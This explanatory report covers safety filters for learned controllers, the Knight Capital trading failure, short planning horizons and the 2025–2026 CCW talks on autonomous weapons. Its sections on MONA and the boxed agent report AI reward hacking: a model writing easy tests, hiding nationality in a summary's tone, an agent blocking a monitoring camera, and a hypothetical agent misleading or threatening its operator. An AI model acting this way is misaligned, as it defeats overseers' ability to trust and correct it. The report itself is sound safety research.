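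For the robot, the backup can brake as hard as possible. Suppose the robot is 12 metres from the wall, moving at 8 metres per second, and the policy commands an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared for the next tenth of a second. The robot would then be moving at 8.3 metres per second with 11.2 metres left. The speed limit at that distance is 8.2, so the monitor brakes instead. It would allow a command to hold the speed at 8.

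Some military aircraft have a backup of this kind. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, whose backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

Simplex is attractive for learned policies because nobody has to verify the policy itself. However, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) that the policy can only operate in conditions that engineers can prove the backup can handle. If they can only prove that the robot brakes at 2 metres per second squared, the monitor has to limit it to 6.9 metres per second, even if it can actually brake at 3 metres per second squared. Jäger and colleagues give the policy more freedom by recalculating the safe range for current conditions and choosing among several backups. Their design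 kept a mobile robot safe when they deliberately introduced faults.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that checks the backup controller's behaviour during operation, so the backup doesn't have to be verified in advance. In a case study of F-16 aircraft flying in groups, neural networks occasionally issued unsafe commands, but the checks prevented every collision.

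Aviation has a standard for such designs, ASTM F3269. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) offers run-time assurance as an alternative to showing that a complex function is safe by design. A manufacturer can use a function that was not developed to traditional aerospace standards, provided that other components keep the aircraft within safe boundaries. Those components must meet the level of assurance set by a safety assessment, according to AI Standards Hub, a catalogue of standards. The manufacturer therefore has a much smaller piece of software to verify.

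### How much a filter prevents and what it costs

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) tested a safety filter on a robot arm working near moving hazards. The arm's learned policy was a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a network that turns images and a written instruction into movements.

| Share of episodes | Policy alone | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
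| Collision | 65.6% | 27.3% |
| Task completed | 62.9% | 61.4% |
| Task completed safely | 29.4% | 50.4% |

The small drop in task completion could be chance, though the experiment was too small to rule out a real drop of three percentage points. Two rival filters had collision rates of 35.7% and 49.0%. If only recorded contact between the robot and a hazard counts as a collision, the new filter cut the rate from 53.9% to 13.2%. By either count, the improvement is large, but the filter is far from guaranteeing that the robot will avoid collisions.

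Filters can do better in simpler settings. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), Oh, Nguyen and colleagues trained a simulated car to reach a goal among pillars, or to drive fast around a circle inside a square wall. Before allowing an action, one of their filters simulated whether the car could still stop afterwards. With this filter, there were no violations in five training runs on each task, and the policies scored at least as well as those trained without a filter. Another filter, which relied on a neural network's estimate of which states were safe, allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred without a filter.

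Oh and colleagues also prove that, in the long run, the best policy under a perfect filter scores as well as the best policy that never breaks the rules. A perfect filter blocks an action only if it might lead to a state from which the system can no longer be sure of avoiding failure. But the proof compares safe policies only with one another, and all of them miss any reward beyond the boundary, which may be much of the total.

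### When the model or the sensors are wrong

The robot's speed limit is based on a distance of 12 metres to the wall, braking of 3 metres per second squared and an instant reaction. If the wall is closer, the braking is weaker or the reaction is slower, a robot driving at exactly the limit will hit the wall.

| What is wrong | Speed at the wall |
|---|---|
| The wall is 10 metres away | 3.5 m/s |
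| The filter reacts 0.2 seconds late | 3.2 m/s |
| The brakes manage only 2 m/s² | 4.9 m/s |

Engineers can allow for such errors if they know how large the errors might be. A filter designed for both the closer wall and the weaker brakes would limit the robot to 6.3 metres per second, about a quarter slower than before.

According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), a filter in practice needs fresh estimates of the system's state with justified error bounds, corrections that the machine can carry out, and a fallback when the calculation fails. The checker's causes of failure must also differ enough from the controller's. For example, a checker that read the same faulty sensor as MCAS would have approved its commands.

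Restricting actions is much harder when a filter has to find hazards in camera images. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), filters that take their safety rules in words had collision rates of 46% to 72% across two tasks when they relied on images to find the hazards. Better sensing may not be enough, because even a filter that predicts danger perfectly still has to find a better action. In *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026), a filter with an exact simulator raised the share of safe episodes by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points in all eight combinations of policy and test, but in one combination the share rose only from 40.4% to 63.4%.

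The proof behind the water tank's shield has a similar condition. If a pressure surge let in 3 litres a second instead of 2, opening the valve at 93 litres could add 9 litres and flood the room. In the game that the algorithm solves, the controller wins if something happens that the model rules out, so the algorithm does not design the shield to handle such events.

Filters thus guarantee safety only within their operational design domain (ODD). Snow on the road could make the policy drive badly and also lengthen the braking distance beyond what the filter was designed for.

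### A wrong list of forbidden states

Someone also has to define which states are unsafe, and can misspecify them just as they can misspecify the reward. The mistake may go unnoticed because the filter still enforces its rules perfectly.

If keeping less water hot takes less energy, the controller could save energy by keeping about 4 litres in the tank forever. The tank would never overflow or run dry, and the valve would hold each position for three seconds, but there would be too little hot water for a shower. Neither the reward nor the shield includes people's need for hot water. A rule that the tank must hold at least 40 litres would fix this, but someone would have to think of adding it.

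Existing filters tend to cover immediate physical dangers. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), filters for vehicles mostly check for collisions, road boundaries and whether a manoeuvre is possible. They don't check whether the vehicle can still finish its mission, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. Changing what a filter forbids can also be difficult, because developers have often trained it for one fixed set of failures. *AnySafe* (2025) describes a filter that can accept a new set while it runs, but this would help only if the operator has noticed that something is missing.

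Still, a list of forbidden states, like the cap on the farm's water, is usually easier to write than a complete objective. The list can also be overly cautious, since forbidding a harmless state reduces performance somewhat but rarely injures anyone.

Leaving a dangerous state off the list matters much more when the policy has a bad objective. Suppose the list contains 99 of 100 dangerous states. A policy that enters a random one by mistake each week would reach the missing state about once every two years, while a policy that earns extra reward in that state would go there whenever it could.

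### Do policies learn to press against the boundary?

When a shield replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, developers have to decide what reward the unsafe action gets. If it gets the reward that the safe action earned, training doesn't teach the policy to avoid it. Alshiekh and colleagues accept that unsafe actions may then be part of an optimal policy. Penalizing unsafe actions doesn't guarantee that the policy will stop choosing them, so in both cases the shield has to stay on after training.

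Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call the underlying problem action aliasing. At 6 metres per second with *α* = 1, the robot's filter turns commands of 1, 2 and 3 into 0. All three earn the same reward, so training does not push the policy towards the one closest to the safe range.

A common remedy is to subtract a penalty proportional to the square of the correction. Commands of 1, 2 and 3 might then lose 1, 4 and 9 points, and the policy would score highest by proposing 0 itself. With one standard training method, Markgraf and colleagues found that the penalty clearly improved performance in balancing a pendulum and a drone, and slightly improved it in managing a building's energy. It slightly reduced performance in a navigation task where the best safe route ran close to obstacles.

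Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured how much policies come to depend on a filter. They trained a simulated drone to follow a figure of eight but required it to stay within bounds 5% smaller than the figure. The reward therefore gave the drone an incentive to leave those bounds, as a misspecified objective might. The table shows average scores out of 250.

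| Training | Score with the filter on | Score with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Without a filter or penalty | 200 | 222 |
| With a filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| With a filter, penalty weight 1 | 214 | 31 |
| With a filter, penalty weight 10 | 211 | 211 |
| With a filter, penalty weight 100 | 202 | 202 |

Policies trained with a filter and a light penalty could hardly follow the path without the filter. Those trained with a heavier penalty could, but every policy still broke the bounds when the filter was off, and none did when it was on.

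Training with the filter also cut the share of training steps that broke the bounds from 82.8% to 0.22%. When the filter was on, the policy trained without it kept issuing commands that would have taken the drone across the boundary, and the filter's repeated corrections made the drone's commands jerky. Training with the filter and a penalty weight of 1 made them less than half as jerky. However, each training step took about five times as long.

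Removing the filter can be far more dangerous when robots share a space. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained three simulated robots to cross an area with four obstacles. With a standard training method, every robot reached its goal without the filter, but 98.3% of episodes included a collision. During training, the filter had shielded the policy from the consequences of unsafe commands. It had also prevented near-collisions, so the policy had never learned to handle them.

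Gadipudi and colleagues wanted to remove the filter because it needs to know every robot's position and intended action, and because its calculation for 20 robots took a third of the time between commands. They trained the policy on the filter's corrected actions instead of its own proposals. They also generated artificial near-collisions, used the filter to calculate an action for each, and trained the policy to copy those actions. Policies that sensed only their surroundings then ran without a filter and had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes with one to three robots. In the hardest of these tests, 93.4% of robots reached their goals. When the researchers ran a policy from that test with 16 robots and two obstacles, 7% of episodes had collisions, so the policy had learned the filter's behaviour only approximately.

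*CBF-RL* (2025) instead combines a filter with an extra reward for safe behaviour during training. A humanoid robot trained this way could then climb stairs without the filter. In tests by Gadipudi and colleagues, however, robots trained with this method collided in up to 44% of episodes when they sensed only their surroundings.

Keeping the filter is safer where the computer is fast enough to run it. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), policies train and operate with the same filter and learn to avoid unnecessary overrides. *FAITH* (2026) also trains the policy through the filter, without adding a safety term to the reward.

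None of these policies disabled or deceived a filter. Proposing actions that the filter overrode did not reduce their reward, so training did little to discourage it. A penalty changes what the policy proposes, but doesn't necessarily keep the system away from the boundary. In Markgraf and colleagues' navigation task, the best actions for the task usually lay outside the safe range, and policies trained with either of two remedies settled on the edge of that range.

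Penalizing corrections may also weaken a useful warning. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues note that a correction reveals an unsafe proposal before anything goes wrong, and its size shows how unsafe the proposal was. An operator who sees the filter correct a robot at the same spot every day might suspect that the robot's objective is wrong, but would miss this sign if the policy had learned to stay just within the filter's limits.

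Policies that stay near the boundary also make errors in the filter more dangerous. Suppose the robot is 12 metres from the wall and its worn brakes can slow it by only 2 metres per second squared. If it is driving at 5 metres per second, it can still stop with nearly 6 metres to spare. At the filter's limit of 8.5 metres per second, it hits the wall at 4.9 metres per second.

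## What does a time limit prevent?

A run-time monitor checks one command at a time, so it can miss harm that builds up from many commands that each look acceptable. Time limits are meant to contain this build-up. But people use "time limit" for three different restrictions, and a system can have any one without the others.

| Limit | What it restricts | Example on the farm |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | How long the system runs before it has to stop or a person reviews it | A check every 6 hours |
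| Speed | How much the system can do per minute or hour | 20 cubic metres an hour per field |
| Planning horizon | How far ahead the objective counts outcomes | Soil moisture today, but not next month |

Limits on running time and speed work the same way whatever the system's goal, but a planning horizon is part of the goal, so it changes what the system has a reason to do. An irrigation controller could run all season and be rewarded only for moisture in the next hour. A controller that runs for one hour but is rewarded for moisture all season has a reason to do something lasting in that hour, such as cracking a pipe next to the sensors.

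### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its trading software that lasted about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US markets, describes the fault in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A function called Power Peg had once done this job, with a counter that stopped it when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the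 work.

When the market opened on 1 August, orders with that setting activated the old code on the eighth server. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending orders to exchanges after the customers' orders were complete. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares short.

The SEC found that several controls were missing or too weak:

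- The router had no adequate check that compared the orders going out with those coming in.
- Stray trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit didn't stop the router.
- The main monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.
- Staff had no procedure that told them when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

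Knight capped the price of many orders, but not of these 212, which had arrived before the market opened. A price cap wouldn't have limited the number of trades anyway. MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX had a similar weakness.

Staff also had a warning, as an internal system sent them 97 e-mails that mentioned Power Peg, starting 89 minutes before trading opened. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The firm later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under its market access rule, which requires brokers to block orders that would exceed preset financial limits (SEC, 2013).

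### Speed multiplied by time

The loss equals the average rate of loss multiplied by the time until the system stops. Knight lost about $10 million a minute. In the table, both the loss and the unwanted positions grow at a constant rate over the 45 minutes.

| Time until the router stops | Unwanted positions | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | $2.5 million | $170,000 |
| 1 minute | $148 million | $10 million |
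| 5 minutes | $739 million | $51 million |
| 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

The real losses in the first rows would probably have been smaller, because a broker can sell a small position without moving the price much. At the average rate, the router would have passed the $2 million limit in under a second. An automatic stop at that point might have kept the loss to a few hundred thousand dollars.

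Faster detection alone would have helped much less. Senior staff noticed large positions building up as soon as the market opened, but the router kept trading while technicians looked for the cause. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. The time before a faulty system stops therefore includes diagnosis and repair, unless staff are allowed to disconnect it before investigating.

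The same calculation shows how often someone needs to check the system. The farm's six-hour check suits an owner who can tolerate 600 cubic metres of waste. A broker losing money as fast as Knight did, and able to tolerate a loss of $2 million, would need a check every 12 seconds. No person can check that often, so the broker has to slow the system down or make it stop automatically.

Limiting the hours of operation would not have helped Knight either. In October 2011 another of its systems had mistakenly used test data to quote prices, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight responded partly by restricting that system to market hours. The router's fault happened during market hours, so the same restriction would not have stopped it from trading. The SEC criticised Knight for responding to such incidents with changes that would prevent only the exact problem that had just occurred.

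Engineers wrote Power Peg by hand, and its failure was a competence error. Its goal of filling customers' orders was right, but it couldn't detect when it had filled them. A learned policy rewarded for trading volume could have done the same damage just as fast, and an automatic stop would have capped that damage too. But like the MCAS case, this one doesn't show how a learned policy would respond to its limits.

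### An agent that gains nothing outside its room

A short planning horizon is meant to remove an agent's reason for pursuing some harmful plans. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter designed a theoretical agent on this principle in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). They worry that a very capable agent would try to gain power over the people who provide its reward so that it could give itself the maximum reward indefinitely.

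The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. If the operator presses a button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets a reward of 0 for every remaining step.

The agent chooses its actions to maximise its reward in the current episode only. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then the rewards for that episode are final. Taking over a bank therefore couldn't increase them, even if the agent knew exactly how to do it.

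Both the room and the short horizon are necessary. Without the room, a short-sighted agent might gain control of its reward before the episode ended. With the room but a longer horizon, the agent could persuade the operator to do something outside the room that would raise its rewards in later episodes. Kovarik and colleagues' robot in the chalk circle had a reason to recruit a helper because the helper's work would serve its goal. The boxed agent has no such reason if it understands its situation correctly.

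### What the proof assumes

The agent has to learn what determines its rewards, and it could learn the wrong explanation. It might conclude that the reward is the number the operator types, or that it is the number stored in the computer's memory. The two explanations make identical predictions until somebody tampers with the memory. But an agent that believed the second might try to trick the operator into starting something after he left that would change the stored number.

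Cohen and colleagues therefore make the agent favour explanations that need little memory to predict an episode. An explanation that needs *ℓ* memory cells starts with a weight proportional to *β*<sup>*ℓ*</sup>, where *β* is between 0 and 1. If *β* is 0.5, ten extra cells reduce the weight about a thousandfold. They hope that an explanation which tracks the outside world as well as the room needs more cells, so the agent ends up with one where outside events don't affect its present rewards.

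The proof assumes that such explanations need more memory, provided they are accurate enough. In a later version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) looked for evidence for this assumption in successful programs for ten simulated control tasks. Programs for larger tasks tended to use wider neural networks. They call this evidence preliminary, and it is weak because two of the walking tasks were the same size by their measure, yet one program's network was four times as wide as the other's.

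The agent must also be able to consider the true explanation of its world, whatever that is. In practice, it would have to consider something like every world a computer could simulate, so the agent is impossible to run. The proof also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer.

Even then, the guarantee applies only in the long run. As *β* approaches zero, the probability approaches 1 that the agent will, from some unspecified episode onwards, always use an explanation that makes outside influence useless. In the online discussion below Cohen's *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), which shared an early version for criticism, the AI researcher Paul Christiano noted an implicit assumption that nothing goes irreversibly wrong before that episode. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent would discover early on that an open door ends its rewards, long before it knew enough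 about the world to make elaborate plans.

### Harm through the operator

The agent still has a strong incentive to influence the person in the room. It earns reward for answers that convince the operator, and their correctness depends on how well he can judge them. In the same discussion, Wei Dai imagined an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether he needs emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes, the agent will answer no, because it could lose up to 40 points if the operator leaves for hospital with 40 steps remaining. Cohen accepted that the design suits only tasks the operator can reward without leaving.

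The agent might also threaten to cause damage outside unless it gets a high reward. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this extremely dangerous, because the operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing after he leaves. But an operator who believes a bad answer will act on it. An agent with no stake in the outside world has no reason to harm or protect it.

One proposed remedy is to put two agents in the room to argue opposite sides of a question, with both losing if the door opens early. This gives each agent a reason to expose the other's false arguments, though the operator still has to judge which agent is right.

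### Replacing foresight with approval

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) apply a short horizon to ordinary training to try to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets an undeserved high score through several steps that wouldn't have worked separately. They consider safe envelopes a sensible precaution in well-understood settings, but hard to construct in the real world, where there are usually many ways to do the same thing.

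Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise its immediate reward plus the rewards it can expect later, so a step that sets up a cheat gets credit when the cheat earns reward. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) replaces the later rewards with an overseer's score of how useful each action seems for the future. The overseer gives this score without seeing what the action leads to.

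- Ordinary training: immediate reward + expected later rewards
- MONA: immediate reward + overseer's approval

An irrigation controller might have 100 units of water in July. Each unit adds 1 point to the value of the harvest if used now and 3 points if saved until August. With a one-day horizon, the controller uses all the water in July, and the harvest gains 100 points instead of 300. If an agronomist also awards 2 points of approval for each unit saved, the controller saves the water, even though its training gives July's decisions no credit for results in August. If she awards only half a point, it uses all the water in July.

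The researchers compared the two methods in three test environments, with the same rewards at each step. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The overseer checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write easy tests and then code that passed them without solving the problem. It got a higher measured reward than the MONA model but did worse on a separate set of thorough tests. With MONA, the overseer didn't have to notice the trick, because the model got no credit for writing tests that made the next step easier.

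In the second environment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected each one using only its summary. The researchers had made nationality predict the right answer perfectly. The model with ordinary training learned to convey nationality through tone. For example, it described the same finances more critically when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. When the researchers changed the nationalities, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model's performance didn't change, and its score was roughly the best possible without using nationality.

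The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An agent with a long horizon learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole, but an agent with a one-step horizon did not learn to do this.

### When approval is imperfect

The hacking returned when approval depended on outcomes. In one version of the loan experiment, a second, fixed model read the agent's summary and made the decision. The agent was still not rewarded for its own later steps, but its approval depended on how good the second model's decision was, and it learned to signal nationality to that model through the tone of its summary.

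Approval therefore has to be based on a forecast, and good forecasts take a lot of work to produce. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tried to automate them with simple classifiers that estimated whether an action was part of intended behaviour or of hacking.

| Training in Camera Dropbox | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
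| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released, so they aren't an independent replication. Heath's own run used only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. The 0% in the last row may only reflect how little the agent had learned, because an agent that rarely pushes a box anywhere has little chance to cheat.

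MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, a model could still write code that recognises each test and returns a stored answer. MONA doesn't remove bad habits a model may have picked up before this training began either, though it gives the model no incentive to use them.

### Harm that continues after the system stops

When Knight's router stopped, the firm still held billions of dollars in unwanted positions, and other investors had traded at distorted prices. In 37 stocks the price moved by more than 10%, and Knight's trades made up more than half the volume. A limit on running time can prevent further trades but can't reverse the effects of earlier ones. A trading system therefore needs a fallback that deals with its open positions, just as a driverless car needs somewhere safe to stop.

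Delayed effects also make frequent review less useful. If overwatering damages roots but the leaves don't turn yellow for ten days, a farmer who inspects the leaves once a day may not discover the problem for 11 days. Inspecting them twice a day would shorten that by at most half a day. Measuring the water directly would help far more, because the farmer wouldn't have to wait for the leaves to turn yellow.

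Some harm happens too quickly for any review. Knight's router made about 1,500 trades a second, and a software agent can delete the only copy of a file with one command. A short planning horizon doesn't solve this either. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to keep each step well below the size at which it could do unacceptable damage by itself, but they concede that nobody knows how small that is for a system with strongly superhuman abilities. Actions that can do serious harm immediately need an authority limit.

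### Memory and successors

Something left over from one run can cause harm in a later one. Knight stopped using its Power Peg code nine years before the code caused the loss, but never removed it from the servers. An AI agent that restarts every hour but keeps its files can likewise continue an old plan from its notes, so the restarts don't limit how long a plan can last.

Memory alone doesn't give an agent a reason to plan across runs. Cohen and colleagues' boxed agent learns from every past episode, but its actions earn no reward for what happens in the next one. The risk is greater when an agent's objective counts later runs, or the success of a copy or replacement, because the agent then has a reason to leave instructions, money or access for its successor.

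An agent may also benefit by accident from changes left over from an earlier run. In Camera Dropbox, an agent that found the camera already blocked could score twice without a long plan. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that, because of such accidents, they can't prove that a short horizon rules out longer hacks, though they consider accidents much less dangerous than deliberate planning. An operator can reduce the risk by restoring the environment to a known state between runs, but only for the parts the operator controls.

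### Tasks that need long plans

A short horizon also excludes good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. MONA would probably not have learned that move, because no overseer would have approved of it. Excluding such moves has no safety benefit in Go, since the rules define winning exactly and a strange move can't hurt anyone. But when the reward is only a proxy, a strange plan could be brilliant or could exploit a flaw in the reward, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

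Farquhar and colleagues saw MONA as preparation for AI systems whose strategies people can no longer follow. They didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, in which they expected developers to be able to detect and correct most reward hacking.

An overseer could approve more ambitious plans if better forecasters, such as a prediction market, helped evaluate them. But forecasters may predict a high reward because they have spotted the hack. In the loan task, traders who noticed the hidden nationality in a summary would expect a correct decision and bid up the summary's price. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why its price was high.

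## What limits have states proposed for autonomous weapons?

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further action by the person who activated it. One existing type is a drone that circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into the radar. Because one strike can do irreversible harm, such a weapon needs limits on what it attacks as well as on how long it runs. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva for more than ten years, and their drafts combine limits on where a weapon may operate, how long it may operate, and what it may attack and how often.

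### Why the drafts name all three

Unlike someone firing a rifle, a person who launches a radar-hunting drone does not choose the exact target, time or place of the attack. The drone attacks whatever matches its target profile, a description of what its sensors should detect when a target is present. It might strike in five minutes or five hours, anywhere within its range.

Anyone who launches an autonomous weapon must still follow international humanitarian law, the law on the conduct of war. It requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, take feasible precautions, and call off an attack if the civilian harm they expect is excessive compared with the military gain. These duties require judgements about particular circumstances. A commander can make them for 40 square kilometres of desert over the next hour, but hardly for a whole country over the next month. Limits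 on area, time and targets keep the weapon within circumstances that somebody has assessed.

Limits on area, duration and the number of strikes also cap the damage if the target profile is wrong. A profile is a proxy for a lawful target, and a drone that looks for a certain radar frequency will attack a civilian weather radar that uses the same frequency. Its sensors are working properly, so this is closer to the irrigation controller's objective error than to a misread image. These limits still hold because they don't depend on the drone recognising anything, whereas a limit on target types depends on the accuracy of the profile that defines them.

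### The draft of December 2025

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) worked on elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). In the version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), section III, paragraph 7 lists five measures by which states should ensure human judgement and control. One is a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations. The others limit the weapon:

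- **Scale (7B).** States limit the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements that the weapon can undertake autonomously, so that the people responsible can anticipate and control its effects.
- **Mission parameters (7C).** The weapon can't significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning while it operates.
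- **Deactivation (7D).** People can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- **Perimeter and targets (7E).** The weapon operates only within a defined perimeter and only against military objects.

The rule on mission parameters protects the other limits. A two-hour limit does little if the weapon can extend it, just as the farm's flow cap did little when it was a number in a file that the controller could rewrite. Self-deactivation matters because an onboard timer keeps running even if an enemy jams the radio link needed to recall the weapon.

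The clauses on scale and perimeter overlap, but a perimeter is more definite. A commander can describe the geographical scope of an operation in a written order with no technical enforcement, while a geofence on the weapon can enforce a defined perimeter.

The draft's measures include no numbers, so they set no maximum area, duration or number of strikes. The European drone rules, by contrast, give formulas for the width of a safety margin. Under the draft, a state could let a weapon hunt for targets across a province for a month if it was satisfied that its commanders could anticipate the effects. The draft also uses only "should" for these measures. An earlier paragraph is firmer and prohibits the use of these weapons if their effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires.

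### What survived in September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus at a session formally held on 4 September 2026, though Human Rights Watch reports that it ended in the early hours of the next day. Statements by delegates and observers over the summer indicate what happened to each limit.

| Limit in the December draft | In the September report |
|---|---|
| Target types, duration, geographical scope | Probably kept |
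| Number of engagements | Uncertain |
| No significant change of mission parameters by the weapon | Kept, as paragraph 36(d) |
| Deactivation or self-destruction | Probably kept |
| Defined perimeter | Probably dropped as a separate rule |
| Military objects only | Dropped by July |

The July 2026 draft no longer contained the restriction to military objects. In *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, objected to the removal. The ICRC welcomed four measures of human control in the draft, one fewer than in December. The perimeter had been in the same clause as the restriction, so it was probably removed too. The deactivation clause presumably remained, since the ICRC didn't complain that it was missing.

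On 3 September the group's chair introduced a further revision. According to the automatic transcript in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he split one measure in two to draw attention to its opening words, and kept the rest because it "remains an essential measure for many". This appears to be the clause on scale, which begins with anticipating the weapon's effects and then lists the limits. He also called one of the measures essentially in line with the group's 2023 report. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* summarises that report as saying that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations. The summary doesn't mention a cap on the number of engagements.

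The rule on mission parameters was still in the text on the last day. Turkey's representative cites it as paragraph 36(d) in a United Nations transcript from a few hours before the adoption. Turkey understood it to permit autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a person has already authorised. The exception for navigation is modest, but the one for self-protection could be large, because a drone allowed to defend itself might attack a radar that nobody had chosen as a target.

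Human Rights Watch reports that the United States and Russia, among others, insisted on changes that weakened the text. The final version no longer refers to the design and development of the weapons, to ethical considerations, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The loss of predictability affects the limits most, because a commander who can't predict how a weapon will behave has no good basis for choosing where and when it may operate. The chair's later summary, in United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, mentions a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects, which partly overlaps with what was removed.

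### Which weapons the limits would apply to

The final report's characterisation covers weapons and other technology "operating together" that can find, choose and lethally attack a target without an operator intervening. The chair stated for the record that the characterisation depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A weapon that picks its own targets within a class, such as tanks, is still autonomous even though people chose the class.

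Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) points out that this wording could cover loose networks in which one sensor detects a possible target, a program elsewhere confirms it, and the closest weapon attacks. The components may change from one strike to the next, so it may be impossible to say in advance what the system consists of.

These limits are harder to apply to a network than to a single drone. A network's perimeter could apply to the launchers, the sensors or the places where strikes land, and only the last of these protects civilians directly. A cap on engagements has to apply to the network as a whole, because if each of 50 launchers may fire twice before a person reviews the results, the network may fire 100 times.

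### The review conference of November 2026

The expert group recommended that the treaty's review conference endorse its elements and decide on future work. Jurist reports that the conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The conference gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. States will decide whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only after the drafting is complete.

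Support for binding rules had been growing. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. A year later the number was above 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 parties to the treaty, which is more than half of its members. During the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots published a higher count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes these 98 as either supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one, which is a weaker commitment.

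The CCW works by consensus, so a majority isn't enough to adopt a protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding one. Austria had argued in September that another round of open-ended discussion would settle nothing, and that differing national interpretations could undermine the law. Switzerland has said that such rules usually have two tiers, banning some weapons and regulating the rest.

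The United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia maintained that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. In September its representative said there was no convincing case for additional restrictions, argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control. Turkey had also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument. China supported developing rules further within the convention and a new mandate that everyone could accept.

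The law already prohibits indiscriminate attacks, as Russia points out, but specific limits would be easier for outsiders to check. After a strike, investigators can examine whether a drone had a working timer and a programmed boundary, which is much easier than establishing whether a commander's expectations about the drone were reasonable. Limits are easiest to check when they include a number, but no draft has proposed one.

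### What the ICRC wants

In its 2021 position, the ICRC proposed banning autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand or predict, as well as those that target people. It proposed regulating the rest by limiting their targets, duration, area, scale and situations of use, and by requiring human supervision.

The working paper of August 2026 keeps this approach and makes two additions to the draft. It prohibits weapons that are triggered by people or have target profiles that represent people, and it again limits attacks to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars.

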